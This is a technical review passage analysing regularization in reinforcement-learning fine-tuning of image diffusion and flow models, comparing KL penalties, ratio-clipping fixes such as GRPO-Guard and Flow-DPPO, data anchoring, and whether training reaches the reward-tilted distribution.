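| GRPO, no KL | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

With β = 0.04, the model improved only about a quarter as much on one to nine objects as it did without a KL penalty. The lighter penalty also slowed learning on these counts, but accuracy on ten and eleven objects was almost the same as without a penalty. Perhaps some of the extra accuracy in the unpenalized run was specific to the counts used in training.

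A β that works well in one experiment can work poorly in another. He and colleagues reached a GenEval score of only 0.81 after 2,000 steps with β = 0.01, compared with 0.95 without the KL penalty. But they had also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which makes the penalty stronger relative to the advantages at the same β. If that deviation is typically 0.25, dropping the division shrinks the advantages to a quarter of their size, so a β of 0.01 restrains training about as much as 0.04 would in ordinary GRPO.

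*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that the same KL weight gives very different results with different generators, and that finding a good weight takes a lot of compute.

A KL penalty may have drawbacks beyond the extra time it takes. *iADD* (2026) compares methods on Stable Diffusion by their diversity at a fixed reward and by their reward at a fixed diversity. Adding a KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but it gave lower diversity and lower reward in these comparisons than the paper's own method, which uses no KL penalty. This suggests that a penalty is not always the best way to trade reward for diversity, though it doesn't show that removing the penalty from Flow-GRPO would help.

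### A firmer constraint on early steps

DiverseGRPO replaces the KL penalty with one that acts only on the first four denoising steps:

L = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/2

Here μ_θ and μ_ref are the means of the next step under the two models. Liu, Huang and colleagues remove the constraint from later steps so that the model can refine details freely. The four steps make up 40% of the ten-step training rollout for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two thirds of the six-step rollout for FLUX.

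The new formula is the KL formula without the division by the step's variance, σ_t²Δ. With equal steps and Flow-GRPO's schedule, a given change in velocity therefore receives the same penalty at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.7. Liu, Huang and colleagues say the new formula also makes the early constraint stronger, but removing the division cannot do this by itself. With a = 0.7 and ten equal steps, the variance at t = 0.9 is 0.44, so removing the division cuts the penalty by more than half. The constraint becomes stronger than ordinary KL only if the penalty's overall weight is large enough to offset that reduction.

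The other part of DiverseGRPO is a bonus for images in small clusters. The table compares the full method with Flow-GRPO without the KL penalty. FID here measures distance from the original model's images, so a lower score means closer to the original.

| Generator and reward | DreamSim diversity | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 → 0.152 | 56.2 → 43.1 | 1.37 → 1.40 |
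| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 → 0.158 | 68.7 → 62.5 | 1.35 → 1.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 → 0.185 | 34.0 → 29.8 | 1.30 → 1.32 |

Diversity was higher in all three comparisons, with no loss on the paper's quality scores. The early-step constraint accounts for only part of this gain. In an ablation that plotted quality against diversity, the constraint helped on its own, and adding the cluster bonus raised diversity significantly further. Constraining more steps also improved diversity, but the gains were limited for the extra compute.

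These experiments show that constraining the early steps is better than using no constraint. Showing that the early steps are the right ones to constrain would require a comparison with an ordinary KL penalty tuned to reach the same reward.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO starts from the idea that a model needs restraint only when the proxy reward is misleading. It identifies suspicious images by comparing the proxy with two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. For each image, it calculates

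U = (win rate on the proxy) − (average win rate on the other two scorers)

A win rate is the share of other images in the batch that the image beats. Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on text legibility but only 20% on ImageReward and 30% on the aesthetic score. Its U is 0.90 minus the average of the other two win rates, or 0.65, which suggests that optimizing for legibility made the image worse in other respects. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest U, about 10% of them. That percentage rises or falls slightly when the average U moves outside its recent range.

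GARDO also updates the reference model. The current model becomes the new reference whenever the divergence passes 0.0001, or after 100 training steps at most. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes, but no longer how far it can move from the original reference. If training converged between updates, ten rounds would have the same optimum as one round with a tenth of the β.

GARDO's third component is meant to encourage variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, as measured by the vision network DINOv3. If two images each have an advantage of 1 and their distances are 0.05 and 0.20, their advantages become 0.05 and 0.20, so the near-duplicate gets a quarter as much credit as the other. Negative advantages don't change, so a bad image gets no benefit from being unusual.

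He and colleagues tested these components on GenEval over 2,000 steps. The table shows the KL run that did not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity (DINOv3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
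| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

The selective penalty and the updated reference together prevented about 70% of the diversity loss without slowing progress on GenEval. Adding the diversity component then raised the diversity score above the original model's. This gain is less convincing because He and colleagues used DINOv3 both to train for diversity and to measure it. However, adding the component also improved the score from HPSv3, which they did not use in training.

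The ordinary KL penalty preserved quality better than GARDO did, but with a much lower GenEval score. Flow-GRPO eventually reached 0.95 on GenEval with the KL penalty, so GARDO's clearest advantage is speed. Removing the division by the standard deviation, which He and colleagues also recommend for countering reward hacking, helped only slightly on its own, raising HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 and diversity from 15.60 to 15.91.

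GARDO can detect an exploit only if the other scorers don't also give it high scores. This is likely when the proxy counts objects or reads text, because an exploit that blurs the background lowers an aesthetic score. It is less certain when the proxy is a preference score, because the other scorers may share its biases.

### Anchoring the model to data

Ye and colleagues see a more basic problem with the usual KL penalty, which compares the current and reference models on states from the current model's rollouts. As training pushes these rollouts toward unusual states, the reference model must make predictions for states it rarely or never saw in its own training, so staying close to those predictions offers little protection. In a video run with β = 0.1, the divergence leveled off midway through training, but unrealistic noise textures still appeared later.

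Data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) removes the reference model from training. At each iteration, it takes an example from a dataset, adds noise to it, and trains the network to predict that noise, just as in pretraining. At the same time, it makes the steps of high-scoring rollouts more probable. The dataset can contain real examples or ones that the original generator made before training began.

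With suitable weights, minimizing the pretraining loss is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence from the data to the model. The usual penalty is the reverse KL. For a set of distinct modes, the two are

reverse: KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) = Σ p_θ log(p_θ/p_ref)

forward: KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ) = Σ p_ref log(p_ref/p_θ)

They treat a disappearing mode very differently. Suppose side views make up 5% of the original generator's elephant pictures, and training makes them rarer.

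| Remaining share of side views | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| 0.1% | 0.046 | 0.148 |
| 0.001% | 0.051 | 0.377 |
| 0% | 0.051 | infinite |

Reverse KL weights each mode by how often the current model produces it, so side views count for less as they disappear, and the total penalty never exceeds 0.051. Forward KL weights side views by their 5% share in the reference model, so its penalty grows without limit as they disappear.

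The difference also affects which images the network trains on. Once the model stops generating side views, its rollouts contain none, so the reverse KL penalty can't be computed on them. If a dataset includes side views, training on it continues to teach the network to denoise them.

Simply swapping one divergence for the other would change the ideal result of training. In their theory, Ye and colleagues avoid this by applying an exponential function to the reward, which gives the same reward-tilted distribution as reverse KL when the data match the reference model. But their theorem doesn't cover their practical algorithm, which omits this function.

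This simplification may help rare modes survive. Take two equally common modes whose rewards differ by 10β. The reward-tilted distribution gives the worse one a share of about 0.005%, while forward KL with an untransformed reward leaves it 4.8%. (The practical algorithm also normalizes rewards within each group, so this is only a rough guide.)

On the text task, DDRL used images generated by the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as its dataset. Accuracy reached 0.823, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.845, but ImageReward stayed at 1.14. In blind comparisons, DDRL's share of the votes was 22 percentage points higher than Flow-GRPO's and 53 points higher than DanceGRPO's.

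The video tests were much larger, with about 9,600 comparisons by fifteen researchers. They covered two sizes of Cosmos2.5, two rewards, and generation from text or from a starting image. In all eight settings, voters preferred DDRL to the original model and to both GRPO methods, by margins of 3 to 23 points. Ye and colleagues had shortened training to 128 iterations to limit reward hacking in the baselines, so the comparison was not unfair to the baselines in that respect.

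This is good evidence that DDRL protects quality, but the evidence that it preserves diversity is much weaker. Ye and colleagues cite high CLIP, PickScore and ImageReward results as a sign of preserved diversity, but these scorers rate one image at a time. Measuring how often rare views still appear across many seeds would test the main theoretical advantage of forward KL more directly.

### Preserving guidance

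All of these methods try to keep the model close to a reference model or a dataset. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that training should protect the structure behind classifier-free guidance, since limiting drift alone is not enough. Without guidance, the pretrained generator Z-Image scores 0.258 on GenEval and 3.02 on DeQA. A guidance scale of 5 raises these scores to 0.667 and 3.92.

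An ordinary KL penalty is the same for any two velocity changes of equal size at a given step, even if one damages guidance and the other is harmless. The paper's method, Conditional Contrast Regularization, instead steers updates using the guidance structure that the generator learned in pretraining.

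## Why does ratio clipping fail across denoising steps?

The KL penalty restrains the model throughout training, while clipping limits how far the weights can move on one batch of rollouts before the generator makes new ones. Clipping does this badly in Flow-GRPO, where it almost never stops an update toward a high-scoring image and stops updates away from low-scoring images mainly at the last denoising step. GRPO-Guard measured this imbalance and calls it the root cause of the reward hacking in its Flow-GRPO runs. Its measurements fit the mathematics well, but its claim about the average ratio needs correcting.

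### The ratio for one step

A stored step landed on x_s = μ_old + σ_t√Δ·ξ, where μ_old is the mean under the model that sampled it. After an update, the current model has a different mean, μ_θ. Let u be the distance between the two means, divided by the step's noise, σ_t√Δ. Subtracting one Gaussian log-probability from the other gives

log ρ = u·z − u²/2

Here z, the component of ξ in the direction of the shift, is a standard normal variable. The first term is equally likely to be positive or negative. The second is always negative, and its size is the KL divergence between the old and new versions of the step.

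The ratio exceeds 1 only if z > u/2, which has probability Φ(−u/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table shows the results for a clip range of ε = 0.2.

| Shift u | Median ratio | Chance of a ratio above 1 | Above 1.2 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 48% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 40% | 27% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 31% | 25% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 97% |

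When u = 4, nearly all low-scoring steps have ratios below 0.8 and no longer affect the weights. Nearly all high-scoring steps still have ratios below 1.2, so training keeps moving the model toward them. The upper limit therefore restricts updates least when the model has moved furthest.

The calculation treats the shift as independent of the step's own noise, but training on a high-scoring step moves the mean toward the point where that step landed. This raises z, so such steps should cross the upper limit more often than in the table. All ratios equal 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping can take effect only if training makes several updates on the same rollouts, as DanceGRPO does.

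### Does the average ratio fall below 1?

Wang and colleagues say that ratio clipping fails across denoising steps. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim and describes the bias as intrinsic to Gaussian policies.

A true importance ratio, p_θ/p_old, has a mean of 1 over samples from p_old, because averaging cancels p_old and leaves the total probability under p_θ. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) derives the ratio's whole distribution for Flow-GRPO's steps and gets a mean of exactly 1 and a median of exp(−u²/2). A few very large ratios balance the many small ones. The average log-ratio is negative because it equals minus a KL divergence, which is true for any two distributions, including a language model's token probabilities.

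The ratios that the software calculates do average less than 1, however, because Flow-GRPO's code averages the log-probability over the latent's D numbers, as does verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.pipelines.schedulers.flow_match_sde* (2026), a port of its sampler. This divides the whole log-ratio by D:

log ρ̄ = (u·z − u²/2)/D

The mean of ρ̄ is exp(−u²/(2D) + u²/(2D²)), which is below 1 whenever D is greater than 1. Averaging divides the negative term by D, but it divides the positive term, which comes from the noise and would otherwise cancel the negative one, by D².

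Wang, Priye and colleagues checked the formula on a tiny version of Stable Diffusion 3, using a reward for images that compress well. At the last of eight steps, the average log-ratio they predicted from the shift in the mean matched the measured value of −0.0027. Their figures imply a typical u of about 9, so large shifts do occur, at least in a toy model. With a u of 9, a true ratio would exceed 1 only about once in a million steps. Its average would still be 1 in theory, but no realistic number of samples would be enough to observe that.

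Averaging also makes a small clip range much wider than it looks. For a 512-pixel image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, D is 65,536. The range of 0.0001 in Wang and colleagues' Flow-GRPO runs then corresponds to a true log-ratio of ±6.55, or true ratios between about 1/700 and 700. To cross the upper limit, a step needs

z > 6.55/u + u/2

The right-hand side is never less than 3.62, so the chance of crossing the upper limit is at most about 1 in 7,000, whatever the shift. The chance of crossing the lower limit has no such bound and rises from about 1% at u = 2 to 88% at u = 5.

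This agrees with Wang and colleagues' counts in Flow-GRPO. No ratios exceeded the upper limit at any denoising step, and large numbers fell below the lower limit only at the final step.

The upper clips are missing because of both the bias and the width of the range. With a range of 0.000001, up to 36% of steps could cross the upper limit. But a narrower range would still be the same for every step, which is a separate problem.

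### One range for unequal steps

A given change in the predicted velocity produces a much larger u late in denoising, because the late steps add less noise. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, the same change produces a u nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, and a KL penalty 81 times as large.

| Time t | Shift u | Chance of falling below the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
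| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 79% |

(These chances assume a range of 0.0001 and D = 65,536.)

A clipping range wide enough for the late denoising steps puts no effective limit on the early ones, which largely determine the composition, but a range narrow enough for the early steps would prevent most of the learning in the late ones. A separate range for each step would work in principle, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because it would require tuning many more settings for every model and task.

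### Normalizing the ratio

GRPO-Guard changes both the ratio and the weight of each step. Wang and colleagues first add back the negative term and then multiply by the step's noise:

log ρ̂ = σ_t√Δ·(log ρ + u²/2) = σ_t√Δ·u·z

The result is centered on zero, so a ratio is as likely to rise above 1 as to fall below it. The noise level no longer affects the result's spread, because σ_t√Δ·u is the distance between the two means. Equal velocity changes in steps of equal length therefore give equal spreads. Verl-omni's version of Wang and colleagues' method also averages the added term over the latent, which is necessary to cancel the bias in ρ̄.

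With this change, clipping above and below became roughly equal at every step. The new clip range of 0.000002, or 0.000004 for PickScore, also makes the limit tighter. Between t = 0.5 and 0.4, where the added noise is about 0.22, GRPO-Guard clips a high-scoring step once u·z passes 0.6, whereas Flow-GRPO clips it only once u·z passes 6.55 + u²/2. Wang and colleagues' ablation doesn't include ordinary clipping with a similarly tight range, so part of the benefit could come from letting the model change less per batch.

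### Weighting the steps

Clipping determines when a denoising step stops influencing the weights, but the gradients of the unclipped steps still differ greatly in size. Before the model's weights have changed, the gradient with respect to the predicted velocity varies between steps as follows:

| Training | Relative size of a step's gradient |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | √Δ/σ_t |
| Flow-GRPO with TempFlow-GRPO's weighting | Δ |
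| Flow-GRPO with ratio normalization | Δ |
| GRPO-Guard (normalization and division by Δ) | equal |

In Flow-GRPO, the late steps have the largest gradients because σ_t is small there. TempFlow-GRPO's weighting multiplies each step's loss by its noise, σ_t√Δ, where Δ is the step's length. This removes the gradient's dependence on σ_t, and ratio normalization has the same effect. The gradient is still proportional to Δ, which varies because real schedules space the steps unevenly. If the last step is six times as long as the first, its gradient is six times as large. GRPO-Guard therefore divides the loss by Δ.

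Wang and colleagues found that gradient sizes varied by a factor of about 20 across Flow-GRPO's steps and about 2.5 across GRPO-Guard's. The paper's weighting for DanceGRPO looks less well chosen. With constant noise, the gradient also contains the factor 1 + σ²(1 − t)/(2t). The paper multiplies by this factor, but equalizing the gradients would require dividing by it. At t = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the factor is 1.4, so the step gets about twice (1.4²) the intended weight.

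Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the text-legibility reward for 480 steps:

- Correcting only the mean of the log-ratio considerably reduced the fall in the gold score, for which Wang and colleagues used PickScore while training on this task.
- Evening out the spread as well reduced the fall further but slowed the rise in text accuracy, because clipping now stopped more of the high-scoring steps.
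- Dividing by Δ brought back some of the speed and protected the gold score better still.
- TempFlow-GRPO's weighting, added to ordinary Flow-GRPO, made learning much faster, but the gold score also began to fall much sooner.

The last result more likely comes from the clipping than from the leftover factor of Δ, which Wang and colleagues blame because it concentrates training on particular noise levels. Ratio normalization without division by Δ over-optimized far less than TempFlow-GRPO's method, even though their gradient table lists the same weights for both. The test also covers only TempFlow-GRPO's weighting, without the branched rollouts that the full method uses to assign credit.

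### How much does GRPO-Guard help?

The table compares GRPO-Guard with the method it modifies. Both were trained for the same number of steps without a KL penalty. The gold score here is the average over three held-out scorers, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.00.

| Generator and baseline | Reward | Training steps | Reward reached, baseline → GRPO-Guard | Gold score, baseline → GRPO-Guard |
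|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text | 480 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text | 540 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

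The rewards are nearly equal within each row, so the comparison is fair in the most important respect. GRPO-Guard had the higher gold score every time, and in the text runs it prevented nearly all of the drop in that score. It also preserved skills that training did not reward. After text training, the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 0.63 to 0.52 with Flow-GRPO but was 0.65 with GRPO-Guard.

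The longest run, 1,860 steps on GenEval, was much less encouraging. GRPO-Guard's gold score ended at 0.89, well below the original model's, and it had prevented only about a third of the damage. HPSv2 had dropped from 0.293 to 0.254 and ImageReward from 1.06 to 0.87. This is not surprising, because clipping only limits how far the model moves from the one that made the latest rollouts. Each iteration starts from the current model, so many small moves can add up to a large one.

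GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate than the baselines, with 0.0001 instead of 0.0003 on Stable Diffusion and 0.0002 instead of 0.0003 on FLUX. Wang and colleagues chose these rates to suit the new gradient sizes. The lower rate probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the final rewards match, but a Flow-GRPO run with a lower rate would have been a useful control.

In a human comparison of 100 image pairs on the GenEval and text tasks, Wang and colleagues found that people clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images for quality and overall. They don't claim a clear advantage in how well the images matched the prompts. On PickScore, GRPO-Guard's sample images show more varied faces and better-proportioned bodies than Flow-GRPO's, but the paper reports no diversity score to confirm the greater variety.

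GRPO-Guard can also work alongside a KL penalty. On the text task with β = 0.04, it learned faster than Flow-GRPO with the same penalty and ended with a higher gold score.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove reward hacking that comes from the reward model itself. If that model gives glossy pictures higher scores, better clipping only makes the generator move toward glossy pictures more steadily. They suggest trying larger reward models next, though these would add a lot of computation because GRPO scores so many images.

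### Limiting the divergence directly

The ratio depends on both how far the model has moved and which noise the sampler drew, so clipping can treat two stored steps differently even if they have the same u. Ping and colleagues' Flow-DPPO avoids this by calculating the KL divergence between the old and current versions of each step. This divergence is u²/2, so it doesn't depend on the noise drawn, and it needs no extra evaluation of the network. Flow-DPPO ignores a step's gradient only if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update appears to be moving the model further from the old one, that is, the ratio is above 1 for a high-scoring image or below 1 for a low-scoring one.

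The second condition was essential. When Ping and colleagues ignored every step beyond the threshold, training collapsed, probably because nothing was left to pull the model back.

Two generators were each trained on several rewards together, including GenEval2 and preference scores. The PickScore and HPSv2 columns below show results on a separate set of prompts, and the last column shows divergence from the original model.

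| Generator | Training | GenEval2 | PickScore | HPSv2 | KL divergence (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 | 0 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 22.07 | 0.349 | 3.81 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 22.32 | 0.354 | 3.33 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 22.58 | 0.360 | 2.49 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | None | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 46.8 | 22.62 | 0.357 | 0.79 |
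| | GRPO-Guard | 49.0 | 21.99 | 0.349 | 1.01 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 57.7 | 22.90 | 0.368 | 0.49 |

GRPO-Guard's benefits may depend on the generator. In these results, GRPO-Guard beat Flow-GRPO on all three scores and drifted less on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On FLUX.2, GRPO-Guard raised the GenEval2 score slightly more than Flow-GRPO did, but it drifted further and scored lower on the separate prompts. It also drifted further than Flow-GRPO when Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on GenEval2 alone.

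But the setup may have put GRPO-Guard at a disadvantage. In all the GRPO runs, the sampler added noise at only three steps, chosen at random from the first half of denoising. This left out the late steps, where Flow-GRPO's clipping is most lopsided and its gradients are largest, so GRPO-Guard had less to correct.

Flow-DPPO did better than both on each generator, but its threshold of 0.0000001 also allows much less movement. If the code averages the divergence over the latent, as the size of this threshold suggests, u can reach only about 0.11 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before the limit applies. With Flow-GRPO's range of 0.0001, a typical step reaches the lower limit at u = 3.6, about 30 times as far. This tighter limit in Flow-DPPO may account for much of the gain. In a test with the CPS sampler, loosening Flow-DPPO's threshold to 0.00001 made training less stable and the final result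 worse.

Flow-DPPO also clearly outperformed Flow-GRPO when Ping and colleagues trained on each batch of rollouts twice. Flow-DPPO kept improving, while Flow-GRPO leveled off or got worse. A limit on how far the model moves should matter most in this setting, because by the second pass the model has already changed from the one that generated the rollouts.

### Predicting the ratio's spread

*λ-Controlled GRPO* keeps the ratio but standardizes it with the mean and spread that the Gaussian formula predicts. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the new ratio is

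ρ̃ = exp(ε·z − ε²/2)

where ε is the clip range, now back at a conventional 0.1 or 0.2. Its average is 1 and its spread is the same at every step.

But u has dropped out of the formula, so ρ̃ reflects the noise the sampler drew, not how far the model has moved. With ε = 0.2, about 16% of steps cross each limit even if the model has barely changed. This clipping can't keep the model close to the old one, so a separate weight reduces the gradient at any denoising step where the average of u²/D exceeds a budget.

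Wang, Priye and colleagues compared their method with GRPO-Guard's ratio normalization in short runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the best checkpoint for each method. On 762 held-out prompts, the text reward was 0.583 with their method and 0.563 with ratio normalization, and 14.4% of images had exactly the right text, compared with 13.0% for ratio normalization. In the PickScore runs, ratio normalization peaked at step 40 and then declined, while their method was still improving at step 80. Their method beat ratio normalization on 61% of the held-out prompts.

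The results on FLUX.1-dev were closer. Ordinary Flow-GRPO scored 0.8430 on PickScore, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.8429 for λ-Controlled GRPO and 0.8383 for ratio normalization. The three methods were statistically indistinguishable on GenEval, and the new method's lead on text was within the margin of error. These tests use new prompts but still score images with the training reward, so they are better evidence about stable learning than about reward hacking.

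## Does the training reach the reward-tilted distribution?

With a KL penalty, the target of training is the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies each image's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. An idealized version of Flow-GRPO reaches this target, but only if its images come from the SDE sampler. Actual training departs from the ideal in several ways, some of which leave the model short of the target while others push it past. Experiments on real generators have tested only indirectly whether training reaches the target.

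### The target

Suppose training could choose any distribution p over the finished images for a prompt, and maximized

E_p[r] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p_ref belongs to the reference model. Define

p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into

β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*)

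Only the last term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p* is the unique optimum.

In the earlier example, noon and sunset beaches start out equally common and have rewards of 0.79 and 0.80. Tilting multiplies the odds of a sunset by exp(0.01/β), so sunsets make up 56% of the images at β = 0.04, 73% at β = 0.01 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.001. Reaching the target therefore doesn't guarantee variety, because the target can make a kind of image too rare to notice, even though it never removes one completely.

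Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring image, however rare it was in the reference model. Repeated tilting converges to the same distribution. *SIFR* (2026) considers a generator that repeatedly retrains on its own images, weighted by their reward. After n exact rounds, its distribution is proportional to p_ref·rⁿ. Sunsets would make up 78% of the distribution after 100 rounds and 98% after 300.

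### Why the starting noise matters

Flow-GRPO doesn't penalize the divergence between finished images. As Liu and colleagues define the objective, it adds up the divergences of the individual denoising steps. Training can't change how often each starting noise x_1 occurs, so the problem splits into a separate one for every start, with the solution

p(x_0 | x_1) = p_ref(x_0 | x_1)·exp(r(x_0)/β)/Z(x_1)

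Z(x_1), the average of exp(r/β) over the images that the reference model makes from the start x_1, replaces the single constant Z. Training can't make the starts that tend to produce high-reward images more common, so those images end up rarer than in the target.

Suppose half of the starts give a sunset 10% of the time and the other half give one 90% of the time. Sunsets earn a reward of 1, noon beaches earn 0, and β = 0.5. The reward-tilted distribution has 88% sunsets. Tilting each start separately gives 45% for the first half and 99% for the second, or 72% overall.

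*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal et al., 2024) identifies this bias as an obstacle to tuning flow-matching models and points out that it is most extreme when the sampler adds no noise. Each starting point x_1 then leads to only one image, so exp(r/β) cancels against Z(x_1) and the optimum is the reference model itself.

A Gaussian example shows the size of the error. Let the starting noise and the image each be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, let ρ be their correlation (not the importance ratio here), and let r(x) = x. Tilting a Gaussian by exp(x/β) moves its mean by its variance divided by β, so the target's mean is 1/β. For a given starting noise, the image's variance is only 1 − ρ², so the mean for each start, and therefore the overall mean, moves by only (1 − ρ²)/β.

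| Correlation ρ | Mean after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 (the target) |
| 0.3 | 1.82 |
| 0.6 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 |

The variance stays at 1 in every row because the reward is linear. With r(x) = −x² and β = 1, the target's variance is 0.33, and tilting each start separately gives a variance of 0.35 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.56 at ρ = 0.9. In these examples the bias leaves the model closer to the original than the target is, with a lower reward and more variety, so it is an unlikely cause of diversity collapse.

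One remedy is to tilt the starting noise as well. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) keeps the generator fixed and trains a second flow to supply better starting noise. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.6, exact tilting would shift the mean of the starting noise by ρ/β = 1.2. This would shift the image's mean by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, the difference between 1.28 and 2.

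### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave the starting noise unchanged and use a memoryless schedule, which makes the reference model's final image independent of that noise. Z(x_1) is then the same for every start, so tilting the distribution of final images separately for each start gives p*.

They count time in the opposite direction, with τ = 0 for noise and τ = 1 for the image. For rectified flow, their schedule is σ² = 2(1 − τ)/τ. Substituting τ = 1 − t gives

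σ_t = √2·√(t/(1 − t))

which is Flow-GRPO's schedule with a = √2. The usual a = 0.7 gives 0.49/2, or about a quarter, of that variance.

The proof is easiest to follow by running the process from image to noise. Consider an SDE that shrinks the image while adding noise:

dx_t = −x_t/(1 − t) dt + √(2t/(1 − t)) dw

Its solution is x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε, the same blend as in pretraining, where ε is Gaussian and independent of x_0. At t = 1 the image's coefficient is zero, so x_1 is pure noise and independent of the image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the denoising SDE with this schedule produces the same distribution of whole paths in reverse, so the starting noise and the final image are independent in denoising too.

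In theory, less noise can also be enough. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) proves that, in continuous time, a process with any fixed positive fraction of the memoryless variance is still memoryless, which covers a = 0.7. The noise rate grows without limit near t = 1, so even a quarter of it eventually removes all influence of the starting point.

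That removal is slow, though. In the Gaussian example, the correlation between the final image and the state at t = 0.999 is 0.001 with a = √2 but 0.18 with a = 0.7. Ten equal steps of Flow-GRPO's sampler leave a correlation of about 0.29 between the image and the starting noise, so the bias would reduce the shift by about 8%. DanceGRPO's constant noise of 0.3 leaves a correlation of about 0.93, so adding a KL penalty to it would allow only about 13% of the target's shift. Real images are not Gaussian, so these figures are only a rough guide.

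Raising a to √2 isn't a practical fix for a ten-step sampler, because the first step would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 to a state whose total noise should have a standard deviation of about 0.9.

### Why the ODE sampler can end up elsewhere

Before training, the ODE and SDE samplers produce the same distribution because the velocity determines the score. An optimally trained model has the right drift for the SDE it trained with, but its velocity and score may no longer be related in the same way. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a = √2 is the only setting that preserves this relationship, so it is the only one that lets a model train with the SDE and still sample from the reward-tilted distribution with the ODE.

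The Gaussian example shows how large the difference can be. After ideal training at noise level a in continuous time, the SDE sampler reaches the target mean of 1/β, while the ODE sampler reaches

2/((1 + a²/2)·β)

With β = 0.5, both give 2 at a = √2. At a = 0.7, the SDE gives 2 and the ODE gives 3.2.

The SDE sampler multiplies a change in velocity by 1 + a²/2, which makes the change stronger than in the ODE. But its score correction also gradually reduces earlier shifts, whereas the ODE carries them through to the end. These two effects cancel only at a = √2. Step length also matters. With ten equal steps, the same example gives about 1.7 for the SDE and 2.0 for the ODE, because several errors happen to offset one another.

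Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, study the reward gap, the difference in average reward between the two samplers after training. They note that a reward on the finished image doesn't control the intermediate scores, so the samplers need not produce the same results. For two Gaussian diffusion models, they prove that the gap vanishes as the noising process gets longer. In those examples, however, fine-tuning can adjust only one number, which shifts the distribution in a prescribed way, whereas fine-tuning a real network can change the distribution in many more ways.

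Their general theorem limits the gap to

L_r·C·max(η, η²)·√(1 + A)

Here η is the noise relative to a standard diffusion sampler, L_r is how quickly the reward can change with the image, and A limits the average squared score. The constant C depends on how smooth the score is and on the largest noise rate in the schedule. The theorem rules out an unlimited gap under these assumptions but doesn't show that the gap is small. It also gives no useful limit for rectified flow's memoryless schedule, whose noise rate is infinite at t = 1.

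### How GRPO changes the target

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation, so a value below 1 strengthens the tilt. For the two beaches at β = 0.04, the ideal results are as follows, assuming the standard deviation stays fixed.

| Rewards divided by | Share of sunsets |
|---|---|
| nothing | 56% |
| 0.2 (spread across a whole batch) | 78% |
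| 0.05 (spread within a group) | 99% |

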